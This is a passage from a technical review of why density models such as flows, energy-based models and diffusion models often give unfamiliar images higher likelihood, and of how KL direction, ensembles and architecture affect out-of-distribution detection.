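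*Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (2021) describes a family of objectives, controlled by a number γ, that approaches forward KL as γ goes to 0 but does not contain reverse KL. When one Gaussian has to fit a mixture, a larger γ gives a wider fit. On CIFAR-10, FID was 37.9 for ordinary contrastive divergence, 29.8 for γ = 1 and 28.0 for γ = −0.5. Moving away from forward KL in either direction improved FID, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to wider or narrower coverage. FID also does not measure out-of-distribution detection, because it depends only on the images a model generates.

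The comparison is simpler with normalizing flows, provided the target density is known. *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) reports training flows with both losses and finds, as others had, that reverse KL is prone to dropping modes. The flows were used to estimate a model's parameters, so there were no OOD inputs to detect.

The main obstacle to the missing experiment is that reverse KL requires values of log p(x), which nobody has for real photographs. However, *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that both directions are practical in some problems, where one can both sample from the target and evaluate its density. Synthetic data meet this condition, so researchers could draw training examples from a known density, fit the same flow in each direction and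 test both monitors.

### Forward-KL fits to a known mixture

Laine and Tomlin drew their data from such a density, a mixture of 20 equally weighted Gaussians in 100 dimensions. They drew the centres at random from a ball of radius 3 and gave each coordinate a variance between about 0.05 and 0.37. The components seem to overlap in two-dimensional projections, but near-empty regions separate them in the full space. In one example, the two closest centres were 3.62 apart.

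The model was also a mixture of 20 Gaussians, so it could have matched the data exactly. Laine and Tomlin fitted it by maximum likelihood five times, from different random starting parameters. Training converged each time, but every fitted model used only about 12 of its 20 components. Some components therefore had to cover several true ones and the space between them, just as the single Gaussian covered two peaks and the gap between them.

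Laine and Tomlin drew samples from each fitted model and checked whether they fell in the typical set of the true distribution. They set the tolerance so that about 95% of a distribution's own samples would pass. Only 34% to 43% of the models' samples passed. One would expect these percentages if about eight fitted components each matched one true component and four others shared the remaining twelve, although other divisions are possible.

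Between 93% and 96% of true samples fell in each fitted model's typical set, so a typicality monitor based on any of the models would raise few false alarms. However, it would also accept most of the misplaced samples. The textbook account predicts this mistake for forward KL. Laine and Tomlin did not fit the mixture by reverse KL, which might have dropped components instead of merging them.

Laine and Tomlin's remedy is to train several models and accept an input only if it is typical under all of them. Different starting points led the models to merge different components, so a gap that one model covers often has low density under another. When they pooled 1,000 samples from each of the five models, 39.9% were typical under every model, and 94.8% of those were also typical under the true distribution.

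They report that the combined test accepts 96.6% of true samples. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, because one of the five models alone accepts only 93.2%, and a test that accepts a sample only when all five models do cannot have a higher acceptance rate than any one of them. Even so, the extra false alarms seem modest for such a large reduction in misplaced samples. Laine and Tomlin prove that models with a low forward KL from the data, but a large KL from each other, can have typical sets whose intersection lies almost entirely within the true typical set. They present these theorems as motivation, not as a way to choose the settings.

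Intersecting typical sets helps only when the models make different mistakes. If every image model in an ensemble assigns too much density to smooth images, the same OOD image may fall in all of their typical sets. The experiment also used the models' own samples as the OOD inputs, so it does not measure the miss rate for OOD inputs from other sources.

### Blended images and the mass-covering explanation

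Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, looked for the same kind of surplus density between classes of real images. They trained a version of the Glow flow that encodes each class as a separate Gaussian. They then gradually blended two correctly classified images from different classes and computed the likelihood at 100 points between them. A half-and-half blend of a cat and a lorry belongs to neither class, so a useful density should be low there.

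On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, blends of two real images were less likely than the images themselves. Only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had blends that all stayed above the detection threshold. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more likely on average than the real images, and none of the blends for 1,179 pairs fell below the threshold, which was strict enough to reject 21% of real CIFAR-10 test images.

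Fetaya and colleagues attribute the poor detection to the mass-covering tendency of maximum likelihood. That tendency could produce high density between classes, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because they trained the MNIST model with the same objective. Another of their experiments suggests that the data also matter. They replaced the black backgrounds of the digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. A flow trained on the new images still classified 98% of digits correctly, but it again assigned blends a higher likelihood than real images. The backgrounds added much variation unrelated to the digit, which Fetaya and colleagues identify as the main difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

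Even a perfect density model can assign higher density to blends of images than to the images themselves. If images followed a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the midpoint of two independent images would have half the variance in every dimension, and its log-density would be 768 nats higher on average. Averaging two photographs likewise reduces contrast and detail, but averaging two digits on black backgrounds produces overlapping grey strokes, which are rare in MNIST. The blending test therefore detects a real weakness in the monitor, but it does not show that the fit was too broad.

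Fetaya and colleagues also combined the flow with adversarial training, hoping to optimise the other KL direction or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but found the combination very hard to train. They give no detection results for it.

Their theoretical example shows why a different direction might not have been enough. It has two equally common classes, built from uniform distributions over balls and shells:

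- Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, and a tiny share λ₁ lies in the ball inside it.
- Nearly all of class 1 lies in a separate shell between radius 2 and radius 3, and an even smaller share λ₂ lies in the same inner ball.
- The model is exact for class 1, but spreads class 0 evenly over the inner ball and the thin shell.

With 3,072 dimensions, Δ = 0.01, λ₁ = 10⁻⁶ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁹, the inner ball makes up only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume over which the model spreads class 0, so the model puts far too little of class 0 inside it. In the ball, 99.9% of real inputs belong to class 0, but the model gives class 1 a probability of more than 99.99%. Yet the forward KL between the true and modelled distributions of inputs and labels is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the reverse KL is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

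A density monitor would not flag inputs in the ball, because the model's density there is about 19,000 times its density in the surrounding shell. An alarm would not be correct in the usual sense either, since inputs in the ball do occur in the data. They are rare, but every input in the shell is within 0.01 of the ball, so a very small change to an ordinary input can lead to a confident mistake. Like the contaminated density described earlier, this example was constructed and did not result from training.

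### Reverse KL between distributions over labels

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) compared forward and reverse KL on out-of-distribution detection and found that reverse KL worked better. But its KL is between distributions over labels, not over inputs.

A prior network is a classifier that separates uncertainty about an image's class from uncertainty about the class probabilities themselves. For each image, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter per class, called a concentration. Large concentrations indicate little uncertainty about the probabilities, even if the probabilities are evenly split between classes. An OOD image should get small concentrations, which indicate high uncertainty about the probabilities.

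Malinin and Gales set the target concentrations by hand. For an in-distribution image, the target was 101 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. For OOD images, which they included in the training data, the target was 1 for every class. The network therefore learned from examples which inputs to treat as unfamiliar, whereas an ordinary density model is trained only on in-distribution inputs.

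The KL direction matters when a familiar image is ambiguous. Suppose there are three classes, and images of a certain kind belong to class A half the time and class B the other half. Forward KL, averaged over these labels, fits the network's single Dirichlet to a mixture with one peak at "certainly A" and another at "certainly B". The best fit has concentrations of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.17, and their total of 0.7 is even lower than the total of 3 for OOD images. Reverse KL instead averages the targets' concentrations, giving 51, 51 and 1, a confident prediction that A and B are equally likely.

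Covering both peaks would tend to cause false alarms here, because spreading probability over different label distributions makes a familiar image look unfamiliar. This is the opposite of the textbook prediction for an input density. On a synthetic dataset with three overlapping classes, Malinin and Gales found that the forward-KL network was indeed more uncertain about familiar inputs near the class boundaries than about OOD inputs.

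They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 as the OOD training data, and tested them on three other datasets.

| OOD test images | AUROC, forward KL | AUROC, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 0.924 | 0.957 |

The difference on house numbers is well within the variation between runs, while the other two differences are larger. The forward-KL network was also a much worse classifier, with an error rate of 14.7% compared with 7.5%. Earlier prior networks trained by forward KL needed an additional classification loss to be competitive, which this comparison left out. Some of the difference in detection may therefore reflect how well each network learned the classes.

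Malinin and Gales say that forward KL would be a sensible choice if the correct target distribution were known for every input, and they do not claim that reverse KL is better in general. Their problem is that the network must learn a distribution over label probabilities when each training image has only one label. Fitting an input density by maximum likelihood does not involve hand-set targets, so their result gives no reason to expect reverse KL to improve a density monitor.

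### Early results for energy-based models

Researchers have done more to compare training methods for energy-based models, partly because early results looked promising. In 2019 Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch reported that an energy-based image model could assign lower likelihoods to OOD images whose likelihoods were too high under flows and autoregressive models. In 2020 Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy model, which also learns from class labels, seemed to provide further evidence that this approach worked. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) compares these models and a newer one, all trained on CIFAR-10.

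| Model | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Glow (flow) | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| PixelCNN++ (autoregressive) | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Du and Mordatch's model | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Joint energy model | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| VERA | 0.83 | not given |
| Improved contrastive divergence | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The flow and the autoregressive model did worse than guessing, while most of the energy-based models did better. The proposed explanation for the newest model's success is that its training explores more of the low-energy regions and so removes spurious ones. This fits the earlier account of short sampling chains.

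All of these models are trained at least partly to minimize forward KL, so the direction of the KL cannot explain the differences between them. The models differ in architecture, sampling and use of labels. Two OOD datasets are also too few to show that energy-based models detect OOD inputs better in general.

### A broader comparison of training methods

Elflein and colleagues tested the promise of energy-based models on more data, training them by contrastive divergence, sliced score matching and VERA. They compared these models with a normalizing flow and the energy score of an ordinary classifier. The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive. The OOD inputs included ten "natural" sets, drawn from other image collections and from classes removed from the tabular data, and ten artificial sets, such as random noise, constant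 values and images with unscaled pixel values.

The score was AUC-PR. With equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, guessing gives about 50% and a completely reversed ranking about 31%. On average, contrastive divergence scored 11.9% higher than the flow and VERA scored 4.3% higher, while score matching scored 4.3% lower. These are relative changes in the score, not percentage points. All three methods did much better than the classifier's energy score, with average gains of 62.9% for contrastive divergence, 55.0% for VERA and 36.4% for score matching.

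The averages combine very uneven results, as a selection of the natural sets shows. The figures are AUC-PR in per cent, with the spread between runs where available.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Flow | Contrastive divergence | Score matching | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 31.6 | 60.7 ± 24.6 | 45.8 ± 7.2 | 37.3 ± 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 50.2 | 76.2 ± 17.4 | 48.8 ± 4.3 | 46.3 ± 8.1 |
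| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.7 | 43.9 ± 5.9 | 57.7 ± 7.0 | 74.0 ± 2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 49.0 | 31.7 ± 0.9 | 67.9 ± 11.4 | 67.5 ± 21.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 93.7 | 76.9 ± 2.7 | 57.3 ± 13.7 | 76.2 ± 22.1 |
| Sensorless Drive | Removed classes | 94.4 | 72.8 ± 16.2 | 67.1 ± 20.3 | 45.7 ± 10.6 |

The flow beat contrastive divergence on eight of the ten natural sets. The exceptions were SVHN and Textures, the two datasets in the earlier table, where contrastive divergence's results varied widely between runs. On MNIST, contrastive divergence consistently produced an almost completely reversed ranking. VERA, which had an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN in the earlier comparison, did worse than chance here. The architecture and training settings differed between the two comparisons, so the training method alone is not enough to predict how well a monitor will perform.

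The 11.9% average gain is doubtful. Averaging the percentage changes across the full results gives about 2% for all twenty OOD sets and −2% for the natural ones. Either way, the evidence supports Elflein and colleagues' conclusion that energy-based models have no consistent advantage over flows.

The scores may also overstate performance. Elflein and colleagues chose between versions of their models using OOD validation data. This data came from CelebA and CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, and from MNIST and KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, for Fashion-MNIST. All four datasets also supplied test images. An engineer who does not know what OOD inputs to expect could not select a model this way.

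### Labels, learned features and bottlenecks

Elflein and colleagues suspected that the models were learning local patterns common to most images instead of the objects in them. They generated images of random noise, smoothed them to different degrees, and scored them with models trained on pictures of clothing. An energy-based model trained without labels gave higher likelihoods to the smoother images. Smoothing did not change the likelihoods from a model trained with labels.

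Adding a classification loss raised AUC-PR on the natural OOD sets by an average of 29.6%, but lowered it on the artificial sets by 11.7%. Most of the benefit came from clothing and tabular data. On CIFAR-10, the added loss improved score matching by 7.3% but worsened VERA by 1.2% and contrastive divergence by 10.8%. Weighting the classification loss heavily also made the model's density increase exponentially with distance from the data, which would explain why noise and other distant inputs became harder to detect.

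Training the energy-based model on a classifier's internal features instead of on pixels raised scores by an average of 53.7% on the natural image sets and 11.0% on the artificial ones. For contrastive divergence on CIFAR-10, the score for house numbers rose from 60.7% to 97.4%, and the spread fell from 24.6 to 1.2 points. But the change made the model fail completely on images with unscaled pixel values, where its score dropped from 58.4% to 30.7%. A monitor that uses learned features may therefore need a separate check for badly formatted inputs.

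The third modification added a bottleneck after each block of the network, a layer that compresses the signal to a fifth of its size. Elflein and colleagues report average gains of 15% to 20% on natural OOD images for the CIFAR-10 models. But their separate results for each bottleneck size imply average changes at the one-fifth size of only −2% for contrastive divergence, 2% for score matching and −1% for VERA. The evidence is better for clothing images, where the same calculation gives gains of 38%, 2% and 8%, respectively.

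Labels and learned features change what information the density depends on, and they often had more effect than the training method. For a developer with a labelled dataset, the choice of features is likely to matter more than the choice between contrastive divergence and VERA.

### Accurate rankings from inaccurate densities

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs well does not show that a model has learned the density correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, generating 80,000 images from it, and fitting both PixelCNN++ and Du and Mordatch's energy-based model to those images. Because the autoencoder generated the data, they could calculate a lower bound on the true log-density of any image.

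The outliers are images generated after setting half of the autoencoder's 64 code values to zero. Zero is the most likely value at each position in the code, so these images tend to have higher density under the true model than ordinary images, even though a random code would almost never produce them. An accurate density model should therefore assign them higher density than ordinary images.

On average, both fitted models got the direction of the difference between the two groups right. But the energy-based model got its size wrong, and the two groups' scores overlapped much more than under the true density. Wang and colleagues suggest that, with so few examples for so many dimensions, the energies far from the data depend more on the network's built-in tendencies than on the training set.

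This makes the success of energy-based models on house numbers harder to interpret. A network that happens to give such images low density is a useful monitor for them even if their true density is not low. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that flags low-density inputs would have worked worse with the true density than with the less accurate energy-based model, because the true density ranked OOD inputs above in-distribution ones. A developer can test a monitor on the OOD inputs they expect, but good results do not guarantee that its energies are right on other inputs.

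### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended energy-based models to larger networks and new tasks, but has not isolated the effect of the KL direction. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) uses the energy of a large transformer as an OOD score and finds that it works better than scores from diffusion and flow-based image generators. However, the scores from those generators were prediction errors, not likelihoods. These errors measure how badly a network estimates the noise added to an image or the direction in which to change it.

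The energy model's training also aligned its features with those of a large pretrained vision network, which could have helped it detect unfamiliar content. One of the competing generators had similar alignment but did worse, so alignment alone does not explain the difference. The comparison still changes the score, the training objective and the model at the same time.

Other recent results come from easier tests. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) combines an energy-based model with an autoencoder and reports accurate detection on MNIST, but its scores are the best reached at any point during training, and a developer without OOD examples would not know when to stop. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an energy function to predictions of how a simulated running robot will move. Energy had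 a correlation of 0.79 with prediction error, so it could help flag unreliable predictions. However, the test data mixed ordinary samples with noise-corrupted ones, and some of the correlation may come from the difference between those two groups.

In a more controlled comparison, Järve and colleagues (2025) used the same learned features to fit a diffusion model, a single Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians and a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump around each training example. The diffusion model detected OOD images better when the familiar data were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, a larger collection of photographs in 200 classes, it did not beat the single Gaussian, perhaps because of poor training or unsuitable settings. Because the estimators differ in flexibility as well as in training objective, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

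## Image experiments: higher likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

Before 2018, researchers widely regarded density models as a safe way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Two groups working at the same time then found that image models often give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the Glow flow on one set of images and tested it on others. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

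| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training source | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| OOD images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.39 | 1.83 |
| Random noise | 15.77 | 8.69 |
| A single constant value | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The CIFAR-10 model assigned higher likelihood to photographed house numbers than to the objects and animals it was trained on, and the clothing model assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The difference for the CIFAR-10 model was 1.08 bits per dimension. These colour images have 3,072 values each, so the average house number scored about 2,300 nats higher than the average new photograph of an object or animal. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few extreme images do not explain the difference.

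Glow trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces. When trained on ImageNet, it gave higher likelihoods to house numbers and, by a smaller margin, to both CIFAR datasets than to ImageNet images. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and a variational autoencoder also gave the unfamiliar dataset higher likelihoods in both pairs in the table.

The inversion disappeared when the researchers swapped the datasets. Glow trained on house numbers assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10, and Glow trained on digits assigned lower likelihoods to clothing. On new house numbers, the house-number model averaged 2.06 bits per dimension, compared with 2.39 for the CIFAR-10 model. The CIFAR-10 model's average log-likelihood for house numbers is therefore about 700 nats per image lower than that of the model trained on them. House numbers still get higher likelihoods than photographs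 under the CIFAR-10 model because they are so easy to compress, which fits the explanation based on entropy.

Images of a single constant value had the highest likelihoods. A monitor that flags low likelihoods would easily detect random noise but would miss the plain grey frame that a failed camera might produce.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested several possible explanations:

- **Training time.** House numbers scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.
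- **Chance differences between models.** Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models gave nearly the same result.
- **The volume term.** House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the log-density of their codes and much higher on the volume-stretching term of the flow's log-likelihood. But the inversion remained in a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input.

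### The variance argument

They then asked when a second dataset would score higher than the training data. Let p be the distribution of familiar images, r that of OOD images and q the model. They approximated log q(x) by a quadratic function around a central image. If both datasets have that image as their mean, and we ignore correlations between pixels, then

E_r[log q(x)] − E_p[log q(x)] ≈ ½ Σᵢ cᵢ · (variance of xᵢ under r − variance of xᵢ under p),

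where cᵢ is the curvature of log q along pixel value i. Where the density has a peak, the curvature is negative, so a dataset with smaller variances scores higher.

In the constant-volume version of Glow, the curvature is the same for all values in a colour channel, and it is never positive. The variances, added up over each of the three channels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The difference in average log-likelihood is then approximately

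(12.3a₁ + 6.5a₂ + 14.5a₃) / (2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the codes and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are squares that depend on the network's weights. This is positive for practically any weights, which would explain why neither longer training nor an ensemble helped. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance, like the narrow Gaussian inside a wider one. As the argument predicts, reducing the contrast of images from either dataset raised their likelihood.

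The approximation is crude, as the researchers acknowledge. It assumes a quadratic log-density, which only a single Gaussian has, and leaves out how pixels relate to their neighbours. Shuffling the pixels in every house-number image would barely change the summed variances, so the formula would predict much the same likelihood for the shuffled images. A flow that predicts pixels from their neighbours would probably assign those images a far lower likelihood. The contrast experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because lowering contrast also makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

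### An AUROC far below 0.5

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured the effect as an AUROC in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. With house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROC was 0.064 for Glow trained on celebrity faces and 0.055 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

A score of 0.064 means that the monitor ranks a random house number as more unusual than a random face only 6.4% of the time. The likelihood separates the two groups well but in the wrong direction, so the monitor does far worse than guessing. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, a monitor set to flag 5% of faces would flag fewer than one in 10,000 house numbers.

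If the monitor flagged high likelihoods instead of low ones, its AUROC on this pair would rise to 0.936. But an engineer without OOD examples would have no reason to reverse the rule, and the reversed rule fails on other pairs. For Glow trained on house numbers and tested against CIFAR-10, it would lower the AUROC from 0.991 to 0.009.

### An ensemble score that worked unexpectedly

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the inversion independently. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.075 against house numbers. They proposed training five models from different starting parameters and using the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) as the score:

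WAIC(x) = mean of log q(x) − variance of log q(x),

where the mean and variance are taken across the five models. An input scores low if the models find it unlikely or disagree about it. The AUROC rose to 1.00 for house numbers and from 0.76 to almost 1.00 for celebrity faces.

This puzzled the researchers, who thought the inversion arose because house numbers lie closer to the centre of the model's code space than photographs do, in a region of high density but little volume. If so, an accurate model would assign house numbers high likelihood, and so would every other accurate model in an ensemble. They checked this by fitting ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian. WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, just as likelihood does, so it should not have detected inputs near the centre as out-of-distribution.

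The log-likelihoods from their Glow models varied more between models for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10 images. Choi and colleagues suggest that the likelihoods of such unfamiliar images depend heavily on a model's starting parameters and settings. This would also explain why averaging five models had not helped Nalisnick's group. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, whereas WAIC penalises differences in its size between models. The penalty is the variance, so if five log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 48 nats, WAIC subtracts about 2,300, enough to cancel the average advantage of house numbers in the first table.

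The method therefore needs models that disagree more about unfamiliar images, and newer models may not do so. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, applied WAIC to five flow-matching models, a recent type of flow that learns to move random noise along straight paths towards images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROC against house numbers was only 0.332, and the variances for the two datasets largely overlapped. With house numbers as the training data, WAIC reduced the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.745. The researchers suspect that flow-matching models give more stable likelihoods than Glow.

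### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside flows for the cause. Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP, consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits the image's values into two parts, often in a checkerboard pattern, and uses one part to transform the other:

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s),

where a small network computes t and s from the part that stays fixed. The sum of the s values is added to the log-likelihood, so training favours large ones. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, which pushes the code away from zero and lowers its density. A layer can therefore afford a large s only where −t is an accurate prediction of the old value.

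So an image gets a high likelihood when the network can predict its hidden pixels from the visible ones. If the prediction errors halve, the layer can double its scale and gain log 2, or 0.69 nats, for each value it transforms. A layer that transforms half the values in a small colour image would gain more than 1,000 nats in total. With a checkerboard mask, the visible pixels nearest to a hidden pixel are its immediate neighbours, which usually have similar colours whatever the image shows. Flat backgrounds are the easiest to predict, which helps explain the high scores of constant images and house numbers.

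The researchers displayed the layers' outputs and found that a flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. They could also recognise the edges of the original image in its code. This evidence is mostly visual, but Choi and colleagues report a numerical result that supports it. Their CIFAR-10 model could not distinguish photographs from upside-down copies (AUROC 0.51). Turning an image upside down changes what a viewer sees but leaves the relations between neighbouring pixels almost intact.

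Kirichenko and colleagues made each layer predict one half of the image from the other half, so that the network could not use immediately neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, but the second and third predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not predict digits this well from the visible half alone. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer had recovered it.

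They tried two changes to make this harder. One was a sequence of masks that forces information about a region through several layers before the flow can use it to transform that region. The other was a bottleneck that compresses the signal inside each small network so that the network cannot simply copy its input. Both changes gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. With the bottleneck, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed about the same. On celebrity faces, the bottleneck improved the ranking, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood.

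Like PixelCNN++, flows can learn a better ranking when their training includes OOD images. When the researchers trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of house numbers, it separated the two datasets clearly, but celebrity faces then scored about the same as CIFAR-10. They conclude that maximum likelihood influences OOD detection much less than the architecture does.

They support this with a proof that training likelihood alone cannot determine which other images score highly. Given any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, they construct a second density that has the same value at every training image and an arbitrarily high value at the OOD images. They do this by keeping the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moving the remaining mass to tiny balls around the OOD images. The second density would fail a test on held-out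 data, because it would assign zero density to almost every new image of the familiar kind. The contaminated Gaussian described earlier is more worrying for an engineer because it would pass that test.

Flows do learn some of what their training images depict. Kirichenko and colleagues used a flow trained on faces to encode an image of a house number, replaced the central part of the code with random values, and converted the result back into an image. A face appeared in the middle. Although the flow had learned to put a face there, pixel-level regularities can still dominate the total likelihood.

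Coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN and VAEs do not have them. PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from others nearby, so a similar explanation is plausible. In a VAE, the likelihood score depends mostly on how closely the decoder reproduces each pixel. Choi and colleagues found that a VAE trained on clothing produced barely recognisable copies of digits, yet the pixel errors were about as large as for clothing.

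### Mass-covering as an explanation

Mass-covering is an obvious possible cause, because the models in these early experiments all maximise likelihood or a lower bound on it. It can explain why a model puts density between groups of training data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, demonstrated this with a small flow and two-dimensional data in two separate peaks. The flow's codes followed a single Gaussian, and stretching one connected region over both peaks left density between them. Points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the data's average of −3.25. When the researchers used a mixture of two Gaussians for the codes and still trained by maximum likelihood, the gap's average fell to −40.11.

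They then trained models on images of trousers and sneakers and used them to score handwritten digits. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of the digits, so a higher figure means the model assigns them a lower likelihood.

| Training images | Distribution of codes | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only | One Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
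| Sneakers only | One Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Trousers and sneakers | Two Gaussians | 2,822 | 2,680 |

If digits scored highly because they fell in the gap between trousers and sneakers, training on one class should have removed most of the effect. Doing so made digits somewhat less likely in three cases and more likely in the fourth. A single class may contain gaps of its own, so the experiment does not rule out mass-covering. Using two Gaussians made a much larger difference than training on one class, and Kamoi and Kobayashi could only partly explain why. But the two-Gaussian method made little difference for Glow on CIFAR-10.

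The images that models generate give a stronger reason to doubt mass-covering. A model that covers a gap puts probability mass there, so its samples should often fall in the gap. In the earlier example of one Gaussian fitted to two peaks, about 25% of samples from the forward fit would fall within one unit of the midpoint, compared with 2% of the data. But image models trained on photographs do not generate house numbers, so the region of high density around images of house numbers must have too little volume to hold much mass, like the thin rod that Kamkari and colleagues describe.

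This also explains the asymmetry between datasets, which mass-covering does not. A model that spread too widely around house numbers should fail to flag some photographs, yet models trained on house numbers detect CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. According to Kamkari and colleagues, complex images vary in many directions and fill more volume. A high density over all of them would add up to a large probability mass, and the model would generate such images. Simple images fill so little volume that a model can assign them very high density while giving them almost no probability mass.

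Forward KL's mass-covering behaviour may add to the problem by leaving surplus density between classes. But the higher likelihood of simple, unfamiliar images is better explained by their predictable pixels and the small volume they occupy. Predictable pixels determine where the model's density is high, and the density can stay high there because such a small region holds almost no mass. Switching to reverse KL would not obviously help, since it also barely penalises a peak with so little mass.

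### Diffusion and flow-matching models

Better image generators have not removed the inversion. The table shows the AUROC when likelihood alone is the score.

| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN as OOD | Trained on CIFAR-10, CelebA as OOD | Trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 0.060 | 0.560 | 0.984 |
| Glow (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 0.055 | 0.529 | 0.991 |
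| Diffusion model (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues) | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.980 |

The 2020 and 2026 results on house numbers are almost the same, and the asymmetry remains. Flow matching minimises a squared error in the direction of movement rather than the negative log-likelihood, so the inversion does not depend on maximising likelihood directly.

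The figures for celebrity faces vary more and may depend on how researchers resize the images. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. Enlarging blurs images, so the detector had probably been responding to blur.

Bomatter and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10 model to score a pool of photographs from CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. The 150 images with the lowest likelihoods were all from CIFAR-10, so the monitor's first 150 alarms would all have been false.

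They then tested the same model on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. Likelihood detected four kinds of random noise almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.20 for Gaussian blur, 0.26 for motion blur, 0.19 for altered contrast and 0.33 for fog. Blur, contrast and fog change an image's quality rather than its content. They matter for a vehicle's camera, where a monitor that flags low-likelihood images would tend to treat a blurred or foggy view as more normal than a clear one.

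In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. Diffusion models usually add a little fresh noise at each denoising step. The researchers generated images this way until they reached a chosen noise level, then denoised the rest of the way without it. For Gaussian data, this gives the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For real images it is only an approximation, but in their tests it always found images with higher likelihoods than ordinary samples.

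Sampling that stopped adding noise early, while the image was still very noisy, produced blank images. Stopping at a moderate noise level produced images like cartoon drawings, and stopping near the end produced blurry ones. The models were trained on photographs of faces, churches and everyday objects, which included no cartoons. In practice, ordinary sampling never returns images with such high likelihoods.

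Blurring new photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Karczewski and colleagues also report a 97% correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its compressed file size, with images that compress to smaller files having higher likelihood. That figure probably overstates the link for ordinary photographs. They calculated it from 192 images at each of seven blur settings, including no blur, so six-sevenths of the set were blurred, and blurring both shrinks the file and raises the likelihood.

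The training data contained no cartoons, which suggests that their true density is low and that the model overestimates it, as Zhang and colleagues argued for house numbers. The effect appeared with face photographs 256 pixels wide, so it is not limited to small images. The researchers also saw a similar pattern in latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code and decode it into an image instead of working directly on pixels.

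## Experiments with corrected likelihood scores

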